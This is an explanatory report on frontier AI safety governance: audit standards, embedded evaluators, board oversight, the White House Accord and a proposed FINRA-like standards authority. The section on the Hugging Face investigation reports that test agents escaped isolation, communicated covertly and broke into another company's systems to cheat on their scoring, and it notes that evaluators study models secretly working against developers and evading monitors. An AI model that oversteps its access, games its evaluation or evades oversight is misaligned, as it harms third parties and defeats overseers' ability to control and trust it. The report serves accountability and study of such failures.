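Appia says that meeting its specifications is "a technical result, not a legal status", so a regulator could still find that a conforming company had broken the law. Its members were still drafting the specifications in June 2026, although Clubic reports that work on the EU's AI Act had been under way from the start. The security company OPAQUE joined in July (OPAQUE, 2026). Appia had not decided whether to run a certification scheme itself or leave that to others, so it is too early to look for effects on developers' conduct.

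### Who writes the standards

ISO's members are 163 national standards bodies. Experts from companies take part in ISO committees through these bodies, but companies do not vote in their own names. Subcommittee 42 of a joint ISO and IEC committee on information technology developed ISO/IEC 42001. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* says that the company participates in this subcommittee.

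The European committee that writes standards for the AI Act has a similar structure. Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* describes how the committee circulated a draft on quality management from October 2025 to January 2026. Countries had 12 weeks to vote and comment, and another 17 partner or liaison organisations could comment. National voting makes it harder for one company to force a text through, but someone has to write the draft first, which takes time and expertise.

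Large developers have the money and experts to join many standards forums. OpenAI names nine forums on standards or shared practice in which it takes part, including Appia and the Frontier Model Forum. If each took a quarter of one expert's time, OpenAI would need two or three people for this work. It could easily afford that, whereas a small charity might have to choose one forum.

Attending so many meetings does not prove that a company weakened any text. To show that it did, researchers would need to compare successive drafts with the comments each company submitted and see whose changes survived. There is slightly better evidence about who is missing from the process. In a review of earlier work, *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025) conclude that people harmed by algorithms are rarely represented in efforts to develop standards.

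Appia's members write its specifications, and they include the companies that will have to meet them. Clubic discussed this under the heading "thirteen giants who write the rules they will have to follow". Appia plans an advisory board of academics, governments and campaigners, who will advise on the specifications but not draft them. Appia tells prospective members that joining early gives them a chance to influence the criteria, and Nemko Digital, whose business is assessing AI systems, says the same.

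The members have different interests in the criteria. Developers would like criteria that are cheap to meet, while certifiers gain from criteria that need a thorough audit. Insurers have the best reason of the three to want criteria that predict harm, because they lose money if certified systems cause more claims than expected, but only one of the 13 initial members is an insurer.

### Customers, insurers and public buyers

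Certification costs money and exposes a company to questions, so the main reason to seek it is to reassure nervous corporate customers. CEPA says a certificate gives these customers evidence that an outside auditor has examined how a supplier manages AI. Bright Defense reports that an executive at Snowflake, a data company, said AWS's certification gave Snowflake confidence in AWS as a supplier. Bright Defense, BDO and the other firms that describe certification as a growing requirement tend to sell help with compliance, so they have an interest in describing it that way.

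Customers mostly care about losses they would bear themselves, such as leaked data or a faulty product. They have less reason to pay more for protection against a model that helps a stranger make a weapon. Like the firms in the six-firm example, they may ignore harm to the public.

Insurers could do more if they covered harm to third parties. Karthik Ramakrishnan, Armilla's chief executive, said at Appia's launch that shared criteria would let underwriters "price AI risk and stand behind it". A lower premium for certified companies would work like the discount for good INPO grades, but only for developers that buy the insurance.

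Public buyers have more reason to consider harm to the public. A government could make certification a condition of its contracts. It could also specify what the certificate must cover, including models that the developer uses only internally, which a developer can leave out when it chooses the scope itself.

European law gives companies a different incentive to follow standards. In July 2026 the European standards bodies published their first standard for the AI Act, on how providers of high-risk AI systems organise their quality controls. According to CEPA, once the European Commission formally recognises the standard, companies that follow it will be presumed to comply with the corresponding parts of the law. The standard is voluntary, but companies that don't follow it have to prove compliance another way. Because it addresses high-risk applications, it would not by itself establish whether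 a frontier model is safe to release.

*Making digital regulation work* (2025) argues that well-designed standards reduce costs because each company doesn't have to work out its own way to comply. It adds that the effects of Europe's AI standards on different industries are not yet well understood. CEPA expects companies to adopt both the ISO and European standards, which small vendors may struggle to afford. If adopting both cost $100,000, that would be 5 per cent of revenue for a company with $2m in sales and 0.001 per cent for one with $10bn. Large developers may therefore welcome a standard that requires a lot of paperwork, since it would make life harder for small competitors.

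### The case for an Audit Standards Board

Manheim and colleagues want a permanent AI Audit Standards Board to decide how auditors should examine AI developers. They claim that industry-led standards and audits "lack credibility and undermine other efforts". They argue that letting an AI developer set the standards for its own audit is as unacceptable as letting a business set the standards for its own financial audit. They call the Frontier Model Forum's work on standards laudable but worry that it could let the industry keep control of the standards.

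Their argument has three other main parts:

- **Standards age quickly.** People assumed that models which only produced text could not carry out projects with many steps. In early 2023 a program called AutoGPT used several copies of a model to attempt exactly that, and no audit had tested for it. A standing board could revise its standards as such things happened.
- **The finished model hides some dangers.** An attacker can corrupt training data in ways that testers can't detect in the final model, so auditors need to examine how the company made it, as drug inspectors do.
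- **Audits work badly in a hostile company.** If managers regard an audit as an obstacle, they may deceive the auditors or fix only what the auditors found. The audit should therefore cover management and safety culture as well.

The board would consist of developers, regulators and members of the public, including people harmed by AI systems. Auditors could work inside a company under confidentiality agreements, but the agreements would be public. Auditors would also report safety failures that the company had already fixed, so that other developers could learn from them.

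The paper's first version, *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (2024), called the creation of auditing standards "actively harmful" because inconsistent standards multiply and companies ignore them. The 2025 version says only that current approaches "can be" harmful. This claim is easier to defend, since an imperfect standard may still be better than none.

The weak standards of the oil industry's lobbying association support the claim that industry-led standards lack credibility. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is a counterexample, since utilities take its standards seriously, but the public can't see its grades. Industry-led standards can therefore be credible to the industry but not to the public, and the claim is stronger when it is about credibility with the public.

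Having a public authority set standards instead of developers would not be enough to remove the incentive to do the minimum. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) argues that a New York City law requiring bias audits gives auditors a reason to meet only the minimum rules on independence. This can lead to "audit-washing", where the existence of an audit distracts from harm or excuses it.

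Existing AI audits also rarely involve independent auditors or provide sufficient evidence, according to IPIE's *Towards A Global AI Auditing Framework* (2025). *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026) reviews work on auditing whole AI systems and finds that more than half of the documents do not specify the auditor's role. Over two thirds of the audits were only concepts or proposals, so the review reflects the state of research more than the practice of certification firms. Both findings support setting common rules, but neither shows that an independent board should set them.

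### Do outsiders know enough?

Supporters of industry-led standards usually argue that outsiders lack the technical knowledge to write good standards for frontier AI. Developers have the models, the training records and the engineers. Vaidya lists AI expertise among auditors as scarce. Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog* reports that some people planning the three companies' own standards body think CAISI, the US government's testing centre, lacks the resources to test frontier models thoroughly. They were not neutral judges of CAISI, because they were considering whether the new body should do such tests itself.

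OpenAI has provided some evidence against the reply, saying that tests by CAISI and its British counterpart "led to concrete improvements in our systems". Outsiders with good access evidently found something that OpenAI's own staff had missed or not yet fixed. Manheim and colleagues also think evaluations may be far less effective unless auditors can talk freely to a developer's engineers. Much of what outsiders supposedly don't know may therefore be things they could learn if developers gave them access.

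Developers' engineers would still need to take part, as Manheim and colleagues accept. INPO borrows hundreds of people from utilities, and a board could borrow staff from AI companies in the same way while giving other people the deciding votes. The companies would have to let the staff they lend criticise a draft that suits the company.

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes overseeing the auditors themselves through an institution modelled on the American body that oversees auditors of listed companies. The institution would have the power to accredit auditors, withdraw accreditation and impose fines. It could also have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access. If the two reached very different conclusions, either an auditor or the standard would be at fault.

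The harder problem for the Audit Standards Board is getting companies to follow its standards. Manheim and colleagues think audits should establish the facts and leave requirements to regulators and lawmakers. They say companies already ignore too many standards. Unless a regulator, insurer or major customer insisted on the board's standards, companies would ignore those too.

### Culture or paperwork

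Manheim and colleagues describe how the nuclear industry uses an approach that goes back to Schein to study culture at three levels: visible things such as documents, the values people profess, and unstated assumptions. Certification audits mostly examine the first level and some of the second. A hospital could pass an audit of its hygiene policy, for example, even if its doctors did not wash their hands.

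Certification could still affect the deeper assumptions over time. If executives have to review safety problems at regular intervals, a safety manager no longer needs courage to raise one. A named person responsible for a risk may also take more care over it than a department that shares it with three others. Neither effect is certain. When American chemical makers had outsiders certify their management systems, researchers found no clear effect on accidents.

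*Frontier AI Auditing* warns that audits of AI developers could become a "checkbox exercise", partly because standards bodies take years to update their texts while AI changes within months. The flexible wording of ISO/IEC 42001 helps it stay current, but it also lets a company satisfy auditors with procedures that have little effect on how it works. A more specific standard would be harder to satisfy with paperwork alone but would need revising more often.

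The certificates are too new for a good study of their effects. On a three-year cycle, Google Cloud's certificate of December 2024 would be due for renewal at the end of 2027. The companies that sought certification early may also have already been the best organised. Researchers could ask staff the same questions before and after their company's first certification, and ask staff at uncertified developers over the same period.

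Auditors could learn more from the records they already sample. Manheim and colleagues expect a responsible company to have caught and reported some of its own safety failures, and would treat a record with none as a warning sign. Auditors could also pick out launches that safety staff opposed and find out what happened next.

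## Outside auditors, embedded evaluators and board committees

An auditor needs internal records and frank conversations with those involved to find out what happened after safety staff opposed a launch. In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began letting small teams of outsiders work inside their companies, after AI systems at both had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. The White House also brokered a promise by six companies to hire outside auditors and give the auditors' reports to company directors.

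### What a full audit would cover

*Frontier AI Auditing* set out in January 2026 what outside auditors should be able to see. Its co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, three organizations that have since taken on work inside AI developers. These organizations know the practical obstacles well, and they stand to gain if audits become common.

Under the proposal, an auditor would verify a company's safety and security claims and judge its practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice. The audit would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, theft of models or data, and wider social effects such as addiction to AI. It would examine the whole company, because a model can do harm before any customer uses it. The auditor would need to see how the company trains its models and allocates its computing power, read its governance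 records and interview its staff. A few members of the audit team could read the most sensitive material on site under a strict confidentiality agreement.

The paper grades audits on four AI Assurance Levels, according to how much the auditor has to take on trust. If a developer says its safety team had three weeks to test a model before launch, an auditor at the first level might rely on the company's own timeline. At the second, the auditor could compare the timeline with internal records and ask the testers. At the fourth, the auditor would have to be able to rule out that the company had materially falsified the records.

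The best current assessments reach only the first level. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that level as a starting point for all frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced. It describes the third and fourth levels as unachievable for now, so even a good audit could miss a determined effort to deceive the auditors.

Under the paper's proposals, auditors would protect their independence by disclosing their financial ties and waiting before moving between auditing and industry jobs. Standard contract terms would make it harder for a company to shop around for a lenient auditor. The company could correct factual errors in a draft but not influence its conclusions. The company's directors and executives would receive the full report, and the public would get a summary or a redacted version.

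The paper treats safety culture and governance as slow to change. Auditors would examine them in depth periodically, while software continuously monitored how the company's systems behaved. A new release or a serious incident would prompt an extra review. This schedule suits formal governance better than culture, since a launch deadline can change people's willingness to object within a week. It would help to interview staff soon after each launch, while they still remember who objected.

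The proposal mainly concerns models that stay on the developer's own computers, so it covers much less of the work of companies that let anyone download their models. Free riding is also a problem if only careful developers pay for audits.

### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI let three outsiders investigate the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they found and the terms they worked under. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies how people might lose control of AI systems.

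The team had planned two days at OpenAI but spent six, because OpenAI invited them back twice to deal with gaps in the data. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They also received more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 records of what individual agents did and how they reasoned.

The first batch contained only about 285 records, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. After the team pointed out its limits, OpenAI supplied 1,196 more, some of which overlapped with the first batch. Wijk and colleagues then tried to trace each of 100 randomly sampled messages to an agent in their records. They concluded that the records included the agents behind well over 95 per cent of the relevant messages. Other auditors could use the same check when a company chooses the evidence. But the messages also came from OpenAI,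 so the check could not reveal anything missing from both the messages and the records.

The investigation established that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had found a way to communicate. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seemed to be to learn how the test was scored so they could cheat.

OpenAI and the investigators had agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had added. All seven concerned the agents and the test. The agreement excluded:

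- whether the incident was part of a wider pattern
- how training had produced the behaviour
- how far the security breach went and whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked
- whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes were adequate.

The investigators therefore had no mandate to ask who had approved the test, whether anyone had warned against it or how managers had responded. Under similar limits, investigators at Peach Bottom would have learned that operators slept on duty but would have missed the management failures behind it.

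OpenAI also kept control of the evidence. The team could not query the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had also blocked its own researchers from accessing. The team had to request data rather than search OpenAI's systems itself. It could describe the broad scope and terms of its work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted in the report.

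METR took no payment, although the team used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. The investigators wrote that they were aware their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected some judgement calls about drafting and redactions. They stand by their conclusions, but refusing a fee does not make investigators independent if they need the company's goodwill for the next investigation. A body whose members had promised access in advance would have less reason to worry about losing it.

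The team also had far too much to read, so it handed most of the analysis to AI agents, which made mistakes that the investigators sometimes took a while to notice. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident, and the team could not rule out that the model had misled the investigators. METR has proposed a fuller kind of investigation that would trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and check whether the developer's fixes addressed the cause. The Decoder reports that METR thinks this could take weeks or months.

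### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to place independent evaluators inside the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. An embedded evaluator works on the company's premises with access like an employee's. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), they can watch a model develop during training, follow decisions about its release, speak directly to staff and check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. This resembles an INPO evaluation, except that the evaluators come from specialist organisations instead of rival firms.

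Anthropic first named the consulting company Accenture as an outside evaluator, with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leading the work. It added METR on 15 October. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have office space, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. They can't see customers' data, legally privileged material or the design of the models.

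Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate a narrow subject and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in this tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the second tier have more access and can publish without approval. Anthropic may require redactions, but the evaluators can publicly challenge them. METR is in the third tier, where evaluators have similar publication rights and access like that of employees.

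These terms followed a dispute over who would control publication. Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports, citing people familiar with the talks, that as late as 5 October both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators published. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that it reserved approval rights for new evaluators while they learned how its models worked. OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports.

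How evaluators are paid also varies. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation* says that Anthropic pays Accenture directly and was discussing trials in which METR and other organisations would use their own money. In the long run, Anthropic would prefer the money to come from a shared fund or the government. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1bn in evaluation over five years.

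Accenture has more at stake with Anthropic than its evaluation fee. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Accenture and Anthropic have run a joint business group since December 2025, and that a group of evaluators published an open letter opposing such ties. A harsh report could endanger that business even if nobody at Anthropic made a threat. METR has fewer commercial reasons to be lenient, and a shared fund would help organisations like it do more of this work.

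### Embedded evaluators at OpenAI

OpenAI announced four assessors on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks:

- Apollo Research examines whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- METR carries out two assessments, of alignment (whether models behave as their developers intend) and of monitoring. Both focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which models learn from rewards.
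- Transluce looks for gaps in the alignment tests that OpenAI runs itself.
- Goodfire analyses models during training to help find and fix problems.

Goodfire will publish its findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, so its role is closer to a technical consultant's than an auditor's.

The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that they have less access than Altman promised. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, reports in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that OpenAI acknowledged METR's assessment would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed.

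The restrictions on assessors talking to staff matter most for safety culture. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded a safety research group, says that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee contacts Apollo without OpenAI's advance approval, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

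Apollo has a team of six at OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may request redactions to protect confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so.

This rule makes sense for technical claims, which an employee might get wrong and a document could settle, but it works badly for claims about culture. If eight out of ten engineers told Apollo they were afraid to oppose a launch, there would probably be no document to prove it. Unless OpenAI confirmed the finding, Apollo might only be able to report that OpenAI had declined to confirm it.

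Some of OpenAI's staff may already be wary of talking to outsiders. In October it dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues "are afraid to speak". OpenAI disputes this account. Even if OpenAI is right about the dismissals, employees who believe Balesni will be careful about what they tell an assessor.

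Better access to staff would also help evaluators work around the limits of model testing. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says it is very difficult to know whether researchers can learn much about other settings from test results. Evaluators can still establish whether managers ignored a warning, even when nobody can predict exactly what the model will do.

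An embedded evaluator can publish a warning but has no power to stop a launch. By early December, neither programme had run long enough to show whether a company would delay a launch because of its evaluators' findings.

### Who can stop a launch

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can stop a model release. When OpenAI made the committee independent in September 2024, it said company leaders would brief the committee on safety tests of major models, and that the committee, along with the full board, could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 kept the committee under the non-profit that controls the company. Under the terms agreed with Delaware's attorney general, the committee can require safeguards and halt a release even if the model meets the company's own risk thresholds.

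A board committee that reviewed only releases would often get involved too late. The break-in at Hugging Face happened during testing, so directors also need to ask about internal use.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has less direct power over a launch. Its trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and hold a special class of shares that lets them elect and remove some of its directors. Anthropic said in 2023 that the trustees would eventually choose a majority of the board and would receive advance notice of certain important decisions. A sufficiently large majority of the other shareholders could change the Trust without the trustees' consent.

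Choosing most of the directors gives the trustees potential influence over everything the company does, including who runs it. But replacing a director is slow, so to stop a launch planned for next week, the trustees would need to have already chosen directors willing to stop it.

Directors and trustees at both companies also depend heavily on executives for information. OpenAI's executives can override an internal safety advisory group, a power the AI Safety Index has advised the company to remove. If executives overrode the group and described the disagreement to directors as a minor technical matter, the committee might have no reason to use its own power.

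### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is voluntary, but the government brokered it and the companies did not set up a body to run it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of checks that each company should have:

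1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use. The controls should also prevent models from hacking into systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the work, receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor, and ensures that the company fixes the problems they find.

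Anthropic's Trust would not satisfy the fourth requirement, because it chooses directors and is not itself a committee of the board.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord does not create a common auditor or set a single testing method, so each company can choose an auditor and agree with it on the scope of the audit. OpenAI says its embedded assessments support its commitments under the Accord.

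The signatories include two companies outside the Frontier Model Forum, xAI and Nvidia. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the White House meeting but didn't sign. Both companies are Forum members. The president obtained a safety promise from xAI, but the Accord isn't legally enforceable.

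On 3 December, officials met representatives of the six companies and announced the following dates, according to CNA (2026).

| Date | What the companies said they would do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a process for putting controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards in place, and "aim to" have the board committee meet to review compliance |

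An auditor hired on the last day of December would have a month to examine the company before the committee met. Apollo's assessment at OpenAI is due to take four months, so if it began in mid-November it will end in mid-March. At companies without evaluators already at work, directors will probably have to rely mainly on what executives tell them for their first review. A second meeting in the spring would be more useful.

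The four layers cover technical controls and who checks them. A company could have all four and still have engineers who are afraid to object to a launch. The Accord's board committee could ask about that fear, but someone would have to tell the directors about it first.

The government may yet apply more pressure. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) says a new federal task force, announced on 4 October, will report within 120 days on AI's risks and opportunities. The board committees are due to meet around the same time. California has gone further and sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a loss of control, and that OpenAI's culture puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. OpenAI can contest these claims, but directors can't safely ignore a lawsuit as they could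 a missed deadline under the Accord.

### What an industry body could tell directors

An industry body could tell these committees how their company compares with others. Suppose directors learn that safety staff formally opposed four of the company's last ten launches and that executives delayed one of the four. They can't easily tell whether that is normal. If they also knew that other developers had delayed launches after half of such objections, they could ask the chief executive why their company did so less often. The Banking Standards Board gave banks' directors this kind of comparison, though it relied on staff surveys.

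There are so few frontier developers that directors might guess which rival a figure came from, so the companies would have to agree in advance on what the body could compare. Records of objections and delays should be easier to share than training methods, though lawyers would need to check that the records did not reveal rivals' launch plans.

METR works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI and could in principle make such comparisons already, but confidentiality limits what it can tell one company about the other. Reuters reported that the measures under discussion in October also included barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. A shared body could collect the information under a single agreement and give every committee the same comparison.

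The industry body should also have the right to meet the board committee regularly without executives present. INPO's president briefed the directors of Peach Bottom's owner only after they asked him to, and by then the plant had been shut for months. AI developers could make at least one private meeting a year a condition of membership, and let the body ask for another before a major launch. At Anthropic, the trustees should attend too, because they can replace directors who ignore a warning.

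The body would need its own evidence, or it would repeat what executives had already told the board. It could get that evidence from the auditors' unredacted reports and confidential interviews with staff. It could also keep a list of earlier recommendations and tell directors which ones the company had not carried out.

A written warning would make it harder for directors to claim after an accident that they had not known about a problem. That gives them a reason to act on the warning, but it could also make companies reluctant to join a body that might send one.

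## The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a body, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, that would decide who is qualified to audit a frontier developer. It is modeled on FINRA, which can fine American brokers or force them out of the business. FINRA's power depends on a federal law and a federal regulator, but the three companies intend to start the new body without either.

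### From Hassabis's proposal to a private body

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed the authority on 14 July 2026, according to 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026). He wanted the United States to lead a standards body like FINRA instead of creating a new federal agency. The body would test the most powerful AI systems before public release. Hassabis wrote that its funding would "likely mostly come from industry" because it would need a lot of computing power and world-class technical staff, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

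By early September, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were privately discussing an AI safety standards body. The Information revealed the talks on 13 September in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*, a day after Anthropic's Dario Amodei called on AI companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with the other two companies.

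The companies first wanted the federal government to oversee the body, and the White House drafted an executive order. Stan reports that the draft did not win enough support inside the administration. In *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of The Information's reporting, 李 writes that the order stalled because Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed it. These accounts could both be true, since the two executives may have influenced officials.

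The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to find a consensus within the industry before the government became involved. That could take a long time, because the consensus would presumably have to include Meta and Nvidia. The plan's strongest opponents could therefore keep the government out of it by refusing to agree.

By 24 September the companies had decided to go ahead on their own. They hoped to open by the end of the year or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Some of their representatives still hoped to involve the government later. By early December none of the three appeared to have announced a launch. Most public information about the plan comes from unnamed people who spoke to reporters in September, and the plan may have changed since.

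The working group considered well-known people from both political parties to lead the Authority. Its candidates for chief executive included Sriram Krishnan, who advised the Trump White House on AI until June 2026, and Arati Prabhakar, who ran President Biden's science office. Its shortlist for chair included Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and the investor David Friedberg. The group had not formally approached everyone on its lists.

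Two possible scientific advisers have conflicts of interest. Beth Barnes runs METR, which has evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI, so she could be advising on the qualifications that her own organisation would need. Paul Christiano sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation and advises CAISI, the government's testing centre. Few people know as much about testing frontier models, so instead of excluding them, the Authority could require advisers to stay out of decisions that affect their own organisations.

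### What the Authority would do

Reports in September described four main functions:

- **Testing before release.** The Authority would support outside organisations that test models before developers release them.
- **Incident reports.** It would write guidelines on how developers report safety and security failures.
- **Earlier promises.** It would define how developers should carry out the voluntary safety commitments they have already made.
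- **Auditors.** It would set qualifications for the people and firms that audit models and developers.

The third function could do the most for safety culture. A developer may have promised to test its models "before deployment" without saying whether that includes deployment to its own staff. A common definition would let a safety manager tell an executive that the company was about to break its promise, and would give an auditor something definite to check. But the companies could agree on a narrow definition that made the promise easier to keep. A company can also avoid being held to any definition by withdrawing the promise, as several developers did with their pledges to pause.

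Incident reports also need common definitions. Without them, a developer that reports more candidly would look more dangerous than its peers. For example, if an AI agent gets out of a test environment and harms nobody, one developer might report an incident and another might record a successful test of its alarms.

Companies that signed the White House Accord are due to hire auditors by the end of 2026, probably before the Authority has written any rules, including qualifications for auditors. The Authority would then have to decide whether to accept the auditors already at work or tell its own founders to replace them.

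The working group had not decided whether the Authority should test models itself. Some members wanted it to run tests in addition to CAISI's, but the group had not settled how to divide the work. Running its own tests would give the Authority evidence that did not come from the developers. It would also cost far more than writing standards, and the Authority would be testing the models of the companies that funded it.

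Developers could also examine each other's models, which OpenAI and Anthropic tried in the summer of 2025. Each ran its own safety tests on the other's released models, and both published their findings. Anthropic found that some of OpenAI's models were too willing to help with harmful requests. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models often refused to answer factual questions when their answers might be wrong, which reduced errors but made the models less useful.

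A competitor has a good reason to look hard for faults, so its tests may be tougher than a friendly peer review. But the method works best after a model is released, when it is too late to stop the launch. A developer would be more reluctant to show a competitor an unfinished model, because the tests would reveal what it could do and when it might be ready. The reported plans do not include visits like INPO's to examine safety culture inside a developer.

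### Which developers it would cover

The Authority would set the benchmarks that determine which models need evaluation, according to 李. Meta and many developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were not expected to be part of the first round. They could come under the standards later if their models became capable enough. The companies had not decided who could become a member or how.

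A threshold based on capability has a clear advantage over one based on company size, since a small company can build a dangerous model. The threshold could be relative or absolute. A relative threshold would cover only models near the current frontier, so a small company that stayed two years behind might never face a test. An absolute threshold would require a test for any model that could, for example, give serious help with a biological weapon. As AI development gets cheaper, more small companies would cross the absolute threshold.

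The absolute threshold makes more sense for safety, because a model does not become less dangerous when a competitor releases a better one. It also means that small companies will eventually have to follow the rules, which makes it more important to give them a say.

Open-weight developers would need some rules of their own. If someone finds a way past the safeguards on a model that runs only on OpenAI's computers, OpenAI can fix the model for every user, but a developer that has published its model can't recall the copies. Testing before release therefore matters more for open-weight models, and incidents are harder to report because the developer often can't see how people use its model. If no open-weight developers help write the standards, the Authority might overlook these differences or write rules that no open-weight release could satisfy.

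### How FINRA controls brokers

FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), was founded in 1939 under a 1938 federal law. Joining was voluntary, but the law allowed members to refuse outsiders the discounts that dealers gave one another. Outsiders had to pay the same prices as the public, which made it hard to earn a profit. For some years firms could choose direct supervision by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator, instead of joining. Congress abolished that option in 1983, and almost every securities firm that deals with the public now has to belong. The NASD became FINRA in 2007, when it merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange.

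FINRA controls its members in several stages:

1. A firm applies for membership, and its brokers have to pass examinations before they can work with customers.
2. FINRA monitors trading and sends examiners to inspect the firm's records.
3. If they find a violation, FINRA negotiates a settlement or brings a case before a hearing panel.
4. The panel can fine the firm, suspend it or expel it. It can also bar an individual from working for any member.
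5. The firm or individual can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court.

In 2021 FINRA fined the trading app Robinhood $57m and ordered it to pay customers about $12.6m. FINRA found that Robinhood had given customers false information, suffered serious outages and approved ineligible customers for risky options trading.

The power to bar individuals matters for safety culture because it applies to the managers who make decisions. A company may treat a fine as a business expense, but an executive barred from the industry can't shift that penalty to shareholders. Reports on the Authority do not mention any similar penalty for AI executives.

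The SEC supervises FINRA closely. It approves most changes to FINRA's rules, can change the rules itself and can overturn penalties. It can also remove FINRA's officers or revoke its registration. Members' fees provide most of FINRA's revenue, but people from outside the industry outnumber industry representatives on its board.

| | FINRA | The Authority, as reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| Must firms join? | Yes, by law, if they deal with the public | No law requires it, and membership rules are undecided |
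| Penalties | Fines, suspension, expulsion and bars on individuals | Not specified |
| Government supervisor | SEC | None at launch |
| Main source of money | Member firms | Probably AI companies |
| Control of the board | More outsiders than industry members | Not specified |

Like FINRA, the Authority would be private and funded by the industry, but it would lack the powers FINRA has to make brokers obey its rules.

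### What a voluntary body can charge for breaking its rules

A voluntary body can write fines into its membership contract, but a member may leave rather than pay. In the earlier six-firm example, a firm saved $30m by skipping a safety measure that the others had adopted. If the body catches half of the firms that cheat, it has to fine each firm it catches more than $60m to make cheating unprofitable on average.

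Now suppose membership is worth $40m to the firm because it reassures customers. A firm facing a $60m fine would leave rather than pay, and lose only the $40m. Its expected cost from cheating would be half that, $20m, so it would still gain by skipping the measure. If the body caught 80 per cent of cheats, the expected cost would rise to $32m, just enough to deter a firm.

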